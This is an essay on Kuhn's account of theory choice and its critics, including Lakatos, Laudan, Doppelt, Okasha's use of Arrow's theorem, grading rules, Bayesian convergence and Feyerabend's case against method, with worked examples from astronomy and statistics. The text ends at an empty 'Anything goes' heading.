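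Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), realism implies that when science goes well, its classifications match real kinds in nature. Sankey, in *Taxonomic incommensurability* (1998), argued that a realist can accept Kuhn's later thesis without difficulty. The thesis implies that some truths cannot be stated in every vocabulary, but not that the same statement is true for one community and false for another.

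Realists also point to what survives scientific revolutions. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who thought light was a vibration in an elastic substance called the ether, worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. When light strikes glass head-on, the reflected fraction is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))², where n is the refractive index. If n is 1.5, the fraction is 4 per cent. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetic fields gives the same formula, which physicists still use although they have abandoned the ether. The British philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that science accumulates knowledge of relations like this one, even when scientists change their minds about the things being related.

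One of Ptolemy's measurements also survived the change in the meaning of "planet". He gave the epicycle of Mars a radius of 39.5 units and its larger circle a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. In Copernicus's arrangement, the epicycle is an effect of the earth's own orbit rather than a real path of Mars. The ratio should therefore equal the earth's average distance from the sun divided by that of Mars. The modern value is 0.656, so Ptolemy had measured the relative size of the two orbits even though he denied that the earth orbits the sun.

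Kuhn could reply that he expected such results to survive. Scientists rarely accept a new paradigm unless it keeps most of the old one's quantitative successes, so those successes will survive whether or not theories are approaching the truth. This explains why scientists reject theories that lose the old results, but not why a theory with such different basic ideas can reproduce them so exactly. Realists have a simple explanation: the old theory had the relations right. But Worrall does not show that scientists are getting closer to the truth about what light is. Kuhn doubted that kind of progress most, and the abandonment of the ether supports his doubt.

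## Shared values without a fixed rule for choosing

Even rivals who agree on what their words mean and on their measurements may share no standards that would settle which of their theories is better. Philosophers call this methodological incommensurability.

McMullin's *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* traces how Kuhn moved from a stronger version of this view to a weaker one. In 1962 Kuhn wrote that each group "uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defense", which suggests that scientists replace their standards along with their theories. By 1977 he thought that scientists in every period share much the same standards, but that these are too loose to determine which theory they choose.

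### The five values

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn listed five characteristics of a good theory. A theory is accurate if its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related parts of nature. It has broad scope if it explains much more than the facts it was designed to explain, and it is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. It is fruitful if it leads scientists to new phenomena or to unnoticed relations among familiar ones. Kuhn said the list was incomplete and did not claim it was original.

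Kuhn called these characteristics values, not rules, because scientists who share them can still choose differently. One reason is that the values are vague. A theory may be simple because it makes calculation quick or because it needs few basic assumptions, and a rival may be simpler in the other sense. Scientists must also decide how to weigh the values when they conflict, for instance when one theory is simpler and the other more accurate. Kuhn thought this decision depends partly on a scientist's experience, philosophical views and personality. He denied that any neutral formula could replace it, and philosophers have since used Arrow's theorem about voting to debate that claim.

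### Ptolemy and Copernicus in 1543

Astronomers in 1543 had no reason to switch to Copernicus's theory on grounds of accuracy, since it did not become more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

Consistency with the accepted physics favoured Ptolemy. That physics put a stationary earth at the centre of the universe, and used this to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly. If the earth turns once a day, a point on the equator travels east at about 1,670 kilometres an hour, and Aristotle's physics could not explain why a cloud should keep up with it. Kuhn called the verdict unequivocal, which is slightly too strong, because physicists also expected heavenly bodies to move steadily around the centres of their circles. Ptolemy had broken this principle by making the motion steady only around an off-centre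 point, the equant. Copernicus removed the equant and counted this as a merit of his system, but he contradicted much more of the accepted physics than Ptolemy did.

Kuhn did not compare the scope of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories. Both covered the motions of the sun, moon and planets, but Copernicus's also let astronomers work out the relative distances of the planets from observed angles. Ptolemy had needed an extra assumption about how the planets' spheres fit together to do this. A follower of Aristotle could answer that Ptolemy's astronomy was part of a larger theory that also explained motion on earth.

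Whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depended on how an astronomer measured simplicity. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. But to explain roughly why planets sometimes move backward, Copernicus needed one circle for each planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn thought needing fewer circles was vitally important to Kepler and Galileo, but that working astronomers, who spent their time calculating, would more naturally have judged simplicity by the work of calculation.

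In 1543 astronomers could only guess how fruitful Copernicus's system would be. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon's. Venus must show all these phases if it circles the sun, but in Ptolemy's arrangement it should never have looked nearly full.

Astronomers therefore had good reason to stay with Ptolemy if they cared most about agreement with physics, or to follow Copernicus if they cared most about an orderly explanation. Kuhn added that if nobody had preferred Copernicus's theory for reasons other than accuracy, nobody would have made it more accurate.

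In his 1957 book on the Copernican revolution, Kuhn called the initial choice between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's a matter of taste. McMullin disagrees, because he thinks Copernicus explained things that Ptolemy only assumed. For example, Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the sun. Ptolemy had to stipulate that the centre of Venus's epicycle always lies on the line from the earth to the sun. If Venus travels round the sun on a smaller orbit than ours, no stipulation is needed. The sine of the largest angle is then roughly Venus's distance from the sun divided by the earth's, or 0.72, which gives 46 degrees. Kepler later noticed that each planet in Ptolemy's system had a period of exactly one year on one of its two circles, although the planets supposedly moved independently. In Copernicus's system, that one-year period comes from the earth's own orbit.

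McMullin concludes that these explanations were evidence for the theory's truth, not just signs of elegance. He makes a good case that Copernicus's followers had more than taste to go on. But the explanations support only part of the theory. Brahe's system of 1588, which kept the earth still, also explains why Venus stays near the sun and why the one-year period keeps recurring, and it keeps the old physics of falling stones. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* describes Brahe as trying to have it both ways, which was reasonable given the values as they stood then.

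### "Mob psychology"

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked with Popper in London, thought Kuhn's account made scientific revolutions irrational. In Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he argued that if each paradigm contains its own standards, scientists who abandon a paradigm also abandon any standards for judging its replacement. On this view, a crisis is a contagious panic and a revolution is "a matter for mob psychology". Scheffler had made a similar charge in 1967, writing that Kuhn's account makes adopting a new theory "an intuitive or mystical affair", which psychologists can describe but nobody can codify as a method. He noticed that other passages in Kuhn's book leave room for critical discussion, but thought they conflicted with its main thesis.

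Kuhn replied in the same volume that his critics had confused the absence of proof with the absence of reasons. In a dispute over a mathematical proof, both sides agree on the premises and rules beforehand, so they can retrace the steps until one of them has to admit a mistake. Scientists who disagree about a new theory may disagree about the premises, or about how to apply them, without either side having made a mistake in logic. They then have to persuade each other with reasons such as accuracy and scope.

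Kuhn also thought that the comparison with a mob was backwards. A mob rejects values that its members ordinarily share, while scientists in a revolution keep theirs. He expected that if scientists did behave like a mob, their science would end, and he gave the example of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose campaign against genetics had Stalin's support.

This is a good answer to Scheffler's charge that reasons play no part, but a less complete one to Lakatos, who was attacking what Kuhn had written in 1962. If the main standards survive a revolution, then the arguments for a new paradigm are not circular in the way Kuhn had described, and he had changed his mind more than he admitted. Kuhn later said that accuracy, scope and fruitfulness are permanent attributes of science, but only if the list is short and the descriptions vague. Vaguer descriptions are easier for everyone to accept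 but give scientists less help in choosing.

McMullin thinks rival scientists share standards of evidence more fully in some revolutions than in others. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists had to rethink some laboratory procedures but did not dispute how to test whether the rays existed. In the seventeenth century, by contrast, Galileo's followers relied on mathematics and idealised cases, such as motion without friction, in ways that Aristotle's followers thought illegitimate. McMullin suspects that science may have needed only one revolution that deep.

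### Why disagreement might be useful

Kuhn thought that a scientific community benefits when its members judge differently. A new theory usually has few successes at first, and nobody would develop it if everyone waited for more. A few scientists with unusual judgement have to take it up early. Kuhn admitted that these early choices are usually wrong, and that a community whose members all made them would soon stop functioning. Differences in judgement spread the risk, because a few scientists develop the new theory while most continue with the old one.

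But this argument supports working on different theories, not believing them. Two astronomers could agree that a new theory has a one in ten chance of being right and that one of them should spend five years on it. Kuhn could answer that few people will devote a career to a theory they think is probably false, so a community may need some members who are overconfident. Even if that is true, the community's need does not make their confidence reasonable.

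If scientists weigh the values differently, their eventual agreement is also puzzling. Hoyningen-Huene answers on Kuhn's behalf that arguments for one theory accumulate until everyone prefers it, whatever weights they use. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* objects that these arguments may have accumulated only because scientists had already moved to that theory and worked on it. It proposes that scientists converge when one theory is better than its rivals on every value, since the weights then make no difference. One of its examples, the victory of Newton's theory over Descartes's, is doubtful because Newton's unexplained attraction conflicted with the accepted view that bodies act on each other only by contact.

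Kepler's ellipses made sun-centred astronomy much more accurate, and in 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the sun on the day Kepler had predicted. Newton then supplied a physics in which the earth could move without leaving the clouds behind. By 1700 an astronomer could weigh Kuhn's values in almost any way and still reject Ptolemy, because the values no longer conflicted, even though they were no more precise than before.

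### Laudan's piecemeal model

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Kuhn had underestimated how far scientists can argue about standards. He counted Kuhn among those who accept that science has rules but doubt that they do much to limit choice. In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan distinguished theories about the world, methods for testing those theories, and the aims scientists hope to achieve. Many earlier philosophers had arranged these in a hierarchy, in which scientists settle disputes about theories by appealing to methods and disputes about methods by appealing to aims, but have nothing to appeal to when they disagree about aims.

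Laudan replaced the hierarchy of facts, methods and aims with a network, in which scientists can use any of the three to criticise the other two. One of his examples comes from medicine. Doctors used to test a drug by giving it to patients and seeing whether they improved. They then learned that many patients improve after taking a dummy pill. This fact gave them a reason to change their method, and they began to compare drugs with dummy pills without telling patients which they had received. Their aim of finding out which drugs work stayed the same.

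Laudan thought scientists can criticise an aim by showing that nobody could achieve it, or that it conflicts with theories its supporters accept. Many eighteenth-century followers of Newton said science should avoid hypotheses about things nobody can observe. But some of the most successful theories of the time, such as Franklin's theory of electricity, involved invisible fluids. By the middle of the nineteenth century, leading writers on scientific method accepted such hypotheses, provided they led to successful new predictions.

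Over time, scientists can replace everything in this way. Suppose they adopt a new theory because it does better by their existing methods and aims. The theory then reveals a flaw in one of the methods, so they change that method. Later they find that the new theory and method cannot achieve one of their old aims, so they give up that aim. At each stage they share something to argue from, but a historian who compares only the beginning and the end will see a complete break. Kuhn eventually described changes in scientific vocabulary in much the same way.

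Whether change is this gradual is a historical question, since the model doesn't guarantee it. The seventeenth century is the hardest case, because Galileo and his opponents disagreed about both theory and method. Yet as McMullin notes, Galileo first attacked Aristotle's physics on its own terms. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo asked what happens if someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, but the two together weigh more, so they should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. An Aristotelian could see the problem without accepting any claim about mathematics or idealised cases, because he already wanted his theory to be consistent.

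In 1977, Kuhn's view was closer to Laudan's than their dispute suggests. He agreed that scientists revise their values in response to new theories, though more slowly than they revise the theories. McMullin finds it ironic that Laudan, who had accused Kuhn of subjectivism, set no limit on how far the values might change, while Kuhn regarded some as permanent.

### Doppelt's defence of Kuhn

The American philosopher Gerald Doppelt argued in 1978 that the most important kind of incommensurability in Kuhn's work concerns problems and standards, not the meanings of words. Followers of rival paradigms can understand each other and share a good deal of evidence. But they disagree about which problems a theory most needs to solve, and each side's reasons for its choice are good only if one accepts its ranking of the problems. Doppelt accepted that this is a moderate form of relativism, since it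 doesn't allow scientists to believe whatever they like.

In 1986 he argued that Laudan had not escaped relativism either. Suppose, for example, that a Newtonian tells a follower of Descartes to stop looking for the mechanical cause of gravity because the best available theory has no place for one. The Cartesian can reply that a theory without such a cause is not the best one, and that Newton has failed to achieve the aim rather than shown it to be impossible. Laudan answered in 1987 that science does have some unambiguous criteria. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, defended Laudan against other critics but concluded that anyone who bases the methods and aims of science on facts about nature must accept some relativism.

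Doppelt is right that Laudan's model does not always produce a single answer, and Laudan allowed that people can reasonably pursue many different aims in science. But evidence that both sides accept can still narrow the choice considerably. Newton argued in the *Principia* that Descartes's whirlpools could not carry the planets at the speeds astronomers observed. A Cartesian who cared about mechanical causes above all still had to explain those speeds, so he could keep his aim but had to change his theory.

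### Whether evidence can count against a value

*Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* explains that, for Kuhn, a choice within an activity is rational if it is based on the values that characterise that activity. This leaves open whether the values are any good. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "value" because two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, thinks Kuhn gave his values no proper foundation, and that scientists should judge their standards by how reliably they lead to the truth.

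McMullin suggests a way to test some of the values. He treats accurate prediction and explanation as the goals of science, and simplicity, fruitfulness and the absence of arbitrary assumptions mainly as means to them. Scientists can then ask whether theories with these qualities have gone on to predict and explain well, and whether there is a general reason to expect them to.

Evidence can sometimes show that it is a mistake to give no weight to one kind of simplicity, having fewer adjustable constants. A curve with ten adjustable constants can pass exactly through ten measured points, but it also fits the errors in the measurements and often misses the eleventh point badly. A straight line that passes near all ten may predict the next one much better. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used results from statistics to explain when a simpler model will predict new data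 better, even though it fits the old data less well.

The historical record is harder to use, because people remember the bold guesses that succeeded. The same love of harmony that drew Kepler to Copernicus also led him to propose in 1596 that there are exactly six planets because there are exactly five regular solids to fit between their spheres. The discovery of Uranus refuted this. To judge how reliable a sense of harmony is, historians would have to count the failures too, and most are forgotten.

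Kuhn doubted that experience could justify the values, because that would require solving the problem of induction, the puzzle of why past success gives any reason to expect future success. McMullin replies that scientists need no stronger justification for their values than for anything else they learn from experience. If McMullin is right, scientists can use evidence to correct mistaken beliefs about which qualities lead to accurate predictions. Evidence helps less when people disagree about the goals themselves. It can show that a goal is achievable, but that doesn't settle whether an astronomer should want only accurate tables or also want to know why the planets move, since both goals are achievable.

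## Formal rules for choosing between theories

Kuhn denied that any neutral formula could combine accuracy, simplicity and his other values into a single verdict. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, examined this claim with the mathematics that economists use to study voting. He found an argument for the stronger conclusion that no acceptable formula exists, and then looked for ways to avoid it. Other philosophers have answered Kuhn with probability theory, which tells scientists how much to revise their beliefs in light of new evidence.

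### Values as voters

Okasha treats theory choice as an election in which Kuhn's values are the voters and rival theories are the candidates. Each value gives a ranking of the theories. Simplicity, for example, gives a ranking from the simplest to the least simple. A rule for theory choice combines these rankings into one overall ranking, as a voting rule combines voters' rankings into a result.

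Kuhn also complained that the values are vague. Okasha answers that scientists can split a vague value into precise ones. In the Copernican dispute, for example, they can split simplicity into "few circles" and "easy calculation". This removes the vagueness, but scientists still have to decide how much weight to give each value.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow listed four conditions that a reasonable voting rule should meet. Applied to theories, they are:

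1. The rule gives an overall ranking however the values happen to rank the theories.
2. If every value ranks one theory above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of two theories depends only on how the values rank those two, and not on where any third theory comes.
4. No single value always gets its way whatever the others say.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent overall ranking, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

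Majority rule shows how the trouble arises. Suppose that three values rank theories A, B and C as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

A ranks above B on accuracy and scope, B ranks above C on accuracy and simplicity, and C ranks above A on simplicity and scope. If each criterion counts as one vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no theory comes out best.

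A points system avoids the cycle. If a theory gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, A, B and C tie with three points each. Suppose the simplicity ranking then changes from B, C, A to B, A, C. A now leads B by four points to three, even though A and B are in the same order as before in every ranking, so the points system breaks the third condition.

A scientist could also let accuracy decide every case and use simplicity only to break ties. This violates the fourth condition, but some empiricists might accept that. Okasha objects that with more than two values, someone has to decide which of the others breaks ties first, and that the theory that fits the measurements best may also fit their errors.

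### No rule or too many

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, because majority rule and many other rules then meet all four conditions. Kuhn's examples mostly involve two theories, such as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's, or Newton's and Einstein's.

Okasha doesn't think this solves the problem, because scientists often have more than two options. Climate researchers compare many models. Someone who finds that two quantities rise and fall together has to consider whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. Even the Copernican dispute had three sides after 1588, when Brahe published his system.

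Kuhn's view and Arrow's theorem threaten rational theory choice in different ways. Kuhn thought that there are many acceptable rules, each with its own weights, and that nothing singles out one of them. If he is right, two scientists can choose different theories without either making a mistake. Philosophers might still find further conditions that eliminate some of the rules. If Arrow's theorem applies, there are no acceptable rules, so a scientist cannot use one to justify even his own choice. Okasha calls this the more serious predicament and finds it puzzling, because scientists do seem to choose sensibly among several theories.

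### Using more than rankings

The economist Amartya Sen attributed Arrow's result to how little information the rule receives. A ranking shows that one option is better than another but not by how much. The points system filled this gap by treating C's place between B and A as a sign that B was much simpler than A. This is unreliable because it depends on which third theory somebody happens to have proposed.

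Okasha's example of a rule that uses more information than rankings is the Akaike criterion from statistics. It scores a hypothesis by taking the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable constants. If a straight line, with two constants, has a log-probability of −12, and a parabola, with three, has −11.5, the line scores −14 and the parabola −14.5, so the criterion favours the line. If the parabola's log-probability were −10, it would score −13 and the criterion would favour it instead. The parabola fits better and the line is simpler in both cases, so a rule that used only those two rankings would have to choose the same hypothesis both times.

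Sen showed that measuring each voter's preferences more finely is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. The rule must also compare one voter's gains with another's. For theories, this means comparing a gain in simplicity with a loss in accuracy, which sounds odd. Okasha points out that a weak kind of comparison may suffice. If each value has its own scale with a true zero and no negative numbers, one can say that a theory has 10 per cent less scope than its rival but is 15 per cent more accurate, and this is enough to escape the theorem.

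Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists usually have such numbers. In the 1940s biologists debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any constants to count. People can say that one theory is more fruitful than another, but not by how much. He also thinks that measures of fit are conventional. Statisticians usually add up the squares of a hypothesis's errors, but they could add up the fourth powers. Suppose one hypothesis misses three points by 2 units each and another misses a single point by 3. The second fits better by squares (9 against 12), but the first fits better by fourth powers (48 against 81).

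Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replied that calling squares "entirely conventional" exaggerates, because they have many useful properties. Otherwise he saw little real disagreement, since he had never claimed that the escape works everywhere. The escape is least useful for the large historical choices that interested Kuhn, where even Okasha thinks scientists may have only rankings. Where it does work, many rules meet the conditions, so scientists again face Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules.

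### Whether the values could have ranked theories differently

The philosopher Michael Morreau challenged the first condition instead. A voter who prefers Labour might have preferred the Conservatives, so a voting rule must handle either preference. But if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it could not have been less simple without being a different theory. Their ranking on accuracy could have been different, because the observations might have favoured either theory. Morreau concluded that a rule for choosing between given theories need not handle every possible set of rankings, and that Arrow's theorem therefore does not rule out such a rule.

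Okasha accepted the criticism but not the conclusion, because economists have shown that Arrow's other conditions often conflict even when voters can have only some of the possible rankings. He thought it was an open question whether fixing the ranking for simplicity removes the conflict.

Fixing how one value ranks the theories does remove Arrow's impossibility result, but the resulting rules are unattractive. Suppose that simplicity always ranks three theories A, B, C, while accuracy may rank them in any order. One rule always puts A first and ranks B and C by accuracy. This rule always gives a consistent ranking, matches the two values whenever they agree, and gives neither complete control. But it ranks A above B however badly A fits the observations. Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, proved that every such rule has a defect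 of this kind, because among any three options a single voter (here, a single value) always decides at least one of the comparisons. Morreau was right that Arrow's theorem does not strictly apply, but scientists who have only rankings still lack a good way to combine them.

### Grading theories

Scientists who cannot measure simplicity or fruitfulness may still be able to grade them. In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) propose that a scientist give each theory one of five verdicts, from "very high" to "insufficient", on each value. The scientist then turns the verdicts into scores from 5 down to 1, adds up each theory's scores, and chooses the theory with the highest total.

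This method meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to scores, provided that a verdict such as "sufficient" means the same for every value, so that a sufficiently simple theory deserves as much credit as a sufficiently accurate one. Gaertner and Wüthrich think that a scientist's project can supply this common meaning. An engineer who wants a more efficient engine, for example, can judge whether a theory is accurate enough and simple enough for that purpose. This is plausible for an engineer with a definite task, but less so for astronomers in 1543, who disagreed about whether their task was to produce good tables or to explain the motions.

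The result also depends on how many verdicts a scientist uses. Gaertner and Wüthrich imagine Anna, who uses three, and Peter, who uses two. They agree that theory 1 is better on one value and theory 2 is better on the other two. Anna gives theory 1 a "high" and two "insufficients", or 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. She gives theory 2 an "insufficient" and two "sufficients", or 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the theories tie. Peter has no middle verdict, so he rates each theory "high" (2) where it is better and "insufficient" (1) where it is worse. Theory 1 gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and theory 2 gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so he chooses theory 2. Gaertner and Wüthrich regard this as a formal picture of the personal element Kuhn described. That is fair, but it also means the method does not remove that element.

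Their treatment of consistency is too crude for Kuhn's main example, the choice between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories. They rate consistency "very high" if a theory contradicts neither itself nor any accepted theory, and "insufficient" otherwise. Strictly applied, this rule would rate Ptolemy's theory "insufficient" because of the equant, the same rating as Copernicus's, which conflicted far more with the accepted physics.

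In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) uses grades without turning them into numbers. He borrows Majority Judgment, a method Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. A theory's overall grade is its median, the middle grade when its grades are in order. If two theories have the same median, the grades on either side of it break the tie, and a theory does better if those grades are higher or closer together.

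For the Copernican dispute, Boyer-Kassem suggests the following grades:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Copernicus and Ptolemy both have a median of Good. Copernicus's other two grades, Very Good and Bad, are further apart than Ptolemy's Good and Fair, so Ptolemy wins. But if simplicity counts double, Ptolemy has two Goods and two Fairs, while Copernicus has two Very Goods, a Good and a Bad, and Copernicus wins. An astronomer using this method would still have had to decide, without any help from it, how important simplicity is.

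Boyer-Kassem chose the median partly because it limits the effect of mistakes. If someone grades a theory Excellent when it deserves Very Good, the average always rises, but the median often stays the same. He starts with eight conditions, including versions of Arrow's, and finds that infinitely many rules meet them. Majority Judgment is the only one that also gives a certain protection against exaggerated grades when the values support opposite choices. A further condition of this kind could narrow down Kuhn's many rules, but scientists who don't expect much error or exaggeration have less reason to accept it.

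A community can also get different results from the same grades, depending on the order in which it combines them. In one of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three scientists grade two theories on three values, and each theory gets four Goods and five Fairs. Two of the scientists give theory A a Good on two values each, so its median grade is Good for most of the scientists. Theory B gets a Good from two scientists on each of two values, so its median grade is Good on most of the values. A therefore wins if the community first works out each scientist's overall grade, and B wins if it first works out a grade for each value. Boyer-Kassem recommends starting with the scientists, because they may not mean the same thing by "simplicity".

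### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians, who take their name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, express a scientist's confidence in a theory as a probability between 0 and 1. Her prior probability is her confidence before she sees the evidence. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given theory is true. Bayes's rule combines them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood if the theory is true ÷ likelihood if it is false).

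The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that Bayes's rule could reconcile Kuhn with the logical empiricists. Kuhn's values help scientists judge how plausible a theory is before a test, so they affect the prior probabilities, about which scientists may reasonably differ. Everyone then uses the same rule to update their probabilities on the evidence. Stegenga objects that combining several values into one prior would need a rule of its own, to which Arrow's theorem would again apply. That follows if scientists start only with rankings. A scientist who directly judges one theory to be twice as plausible as its rival is using more than a ranking, though she cannot use Bayes's rule to determine whether that judgement is good.

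Suppose that one scientist gives a theory a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. They then see a result that both think is ten times likelier if the theory is false. The first scientist's odds were 9 to 1 in favour and fall to 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.47. The second scientist's odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 90, or about 0.01. A second, independent result of the same strength has a similar effect:

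| | First scientist | Second scientist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After one result | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| After two results | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

The two scientists started far apart, but after two results both think the theory is probably false. The first scientist's odds are still 81 times the second's, but this matters little once both probabilities are close to zero.

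The calculation depends on the two scientists agreeing about the likelihoods. If the first thinks the result is equally likely whether the theory is true or false, his odds are multiplied by 1 and his probability stays at 0.9, however many such results come in. The second scientist's probability still falls to 0.01 and then to 0.001. Both have seen the same evidence and followed Bayes's rule, but the difference between their probabilities has grown from 0.8 to almost 0.9.

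Brahe and the Copernicans may have disagreed in this way about stellar parallax. Suppose Brahe thought there was a 0.9 probability that the stars were close enough for him to see them shift if the earth moved. For him, the probability of seeing no shift would then be 0.1 if the earth moves and 1 if it stands still, so the missing shift would be ten times as likely if Copernicus was wrong as if he was right. A Copernican who was sure the stars were too far away would give it a probability of 1 either way and learn nothing from it. The numbers are invented, but they show how Duhem's problem arises again when we use Bayes's rule. Independent evidence about the distance of the stars should bring the two sides' likelihoods closer together.

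John Earman, a critic of the 1919 eclipse analysis, examined the general case in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, people with different priors will almost certainly come to agree if they collect enough evidence. They must rule out the same possibilities at the start, because a theory with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. The evidence must also be able to distinguish the theories, which it could not do for the one-fluid and two-fluid theories of electricity. Even when these conditions hold, the theorems guarantee agreement only in the long run, with no indication of how long that is. A scientist who starts at odds of a million to one against a theory needs six results as strong as those in the example to reach even odds.

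Bayesians therefore have a good answer to the charge that different starting points make agreement a matter of luck or persuasion. Their answer is much weaker when scientists disagree about what evidence to expect if a theory is true, and rival frameworks are especially likely to cause such disagreement.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Applying Bayes's rule also requires the likelihood of the evidence if a theory is false. That likelihood depends on all the alternatives to the theory, including some that nobody has yet proposed. In 1900, for example, astronomers could not calculate how probable the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was under some unknown theory of gravity. Kuhn raised much the same objection to theories of probability.

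Salmon responded by comparing only the theories that scientists actually have. The ratio between the probabilities of two theories depends on their priors and on the likelihood of the evidence under each, so unknown theories drop out of the calculation. Okasha also describes the Bayesian method as ranking theories by prior times likelihood. This fits Kuhn's preference for comparing actual rivals. But the ratio doesn't show how probable either theory is. If one theory is nine times as probable as its rival, its probability could be 0.9, or it could be 0.09 with most of the rest belonging to theories that nobody has proposed.

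New theories pose a further problem for Bayes's rule. Suppose an astronomer in 1580 gives Ptolemy's system a probability of 0.6 and Copernicus's 0.4. That leaves 0 for the system Brahe publishes eight years later, and no evidence can raise it. The astronomer could have reserved 0.1 for unknown theories and given some of it to Brahe's, but he may well think the new system deserves more than 0.1. He then has to revise all his probabilities, and Bayes's rule provides no method for this because he has learned of a new possibility, not a new observation. Earman thought that scientists have to reassess plausibility in this way when a revolution introduces new theories, and that they do so by argument and persuasion, much as Kuhn had described.

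It is hard to judge how much probability to reserve for theories no one has thought of yet. The American philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. His examples give a reason to reserve more than seems natural, but they don't show how much. An astronomer in 1900 could have shown that the evidence overwhelmingly favoured Newton's theory over Descartes's, but would still have had no good way to decide how much probability to reserve for a theory not yet invented, such as Einstein's.

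## Feyerabend's case against fixed rules of method

Scientists can try to invent new theories even if they cannot say how probable those theories are before inventing them. Feyerabend thought they should always be doing this, even when their present theory seems to be working. This conflicts with the common rule that new hypotheses should agree with well-confirmed theories, and he eventually concluded that no rule of method holds in every case.

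In *Against Method*, Feyerabend (1975) used the history of science to argue for this conclusion. The book began at a party in 1970, when Lakatos suggested that Feyerabend write down his strange ideas so that Lakatos could reply to them. Lakatos died in February 1974, and Feyerabend published only his own half. He later called it a letter to a friend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he admitted to replacing moderate passages from his earlier papers with more outrageous ones because he loved to shock people. Hacking, in *Introduction to the Fourth Edition*, remembers him as "adored by the young, loathed by the established".

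### Rules that scientists have broken

The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For every rule that philosophers have proposed for all of science, there is an episode in which scientists broke it and made progress.
2. They would not have made that progress if they had kept the rule.
3. A rule that would have prevented progress does not bind scientists in every case.
4. So none of these rules binds scientists in every case.

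Many of Feyerabend's examples concern the rule that scientists should give up a theory when it contradicts plain facts. Newton thought that light consists of very narrow rays. A mirror's surface is rough compared with the width of such a ray, so a mirror should scatter light and look like a wall. Newton saw the problem but kept his theory, adding the assumption that a mirror reflects light by a power spread evenly over its surface. His teacher Isaac Barrow accepted a principle of optics which implies that an object at the focus of a lens should look infinitely far away. Barrow reported that such objects sometimes look nearer than they do to the naked eye, but he kept the principle.

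The calculation of Mercury's orbit breaks the rule that scientists should not combine theories that contradict each other. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. Of these, 5,026 come from the slow movement of the astronomers' reference system, and 531 come from the pull of the other planets, as calculated with Newton's theory. General relativity accounts for the remaining 43. As Feyerabend pointed out, the full calculation therefore combines general relativity with a theory it contradicts.

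Critics mostly deny the second premise, and the case of Mercury shows why. Relativity gives almost the same value as Newton's theory for the pull of the other planets, so physicists who use Newton's figure are only saving themselves work. They break the rule, but they could get the same result without breaking it. To defend the premise, Feyerabend has to show what would have happened if scientists had followed the rule, and historical records rarely show that.

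Whether the first premise is true depends on how one words the rule. Newton and Barrow broke the rule "give up any theory that contradicts a fact", but not the rule "give up a theory when a rival does everything it does and also explains the awkward fact", because neither had such a rival. Feyerabend would need a new counterexample for each improved rule. He could not examine rules nobody had proposed yet, so if he meant that every future rule will fail too, he was generalising from the ones he had examined.

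Feyerabend also seems to need a standard of progress, which itself looks like a rule. He answered that readers could use whatever standard they liked. His opponents already regarded the work of Newton and Galileo as progress, so they had to give up either that judgement or their rule. This is a fair argument against someone who holds both views, but it doesn't work against a reader who is willing to say that Galileo got the right answer by bad methods.

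### "Anything goes"

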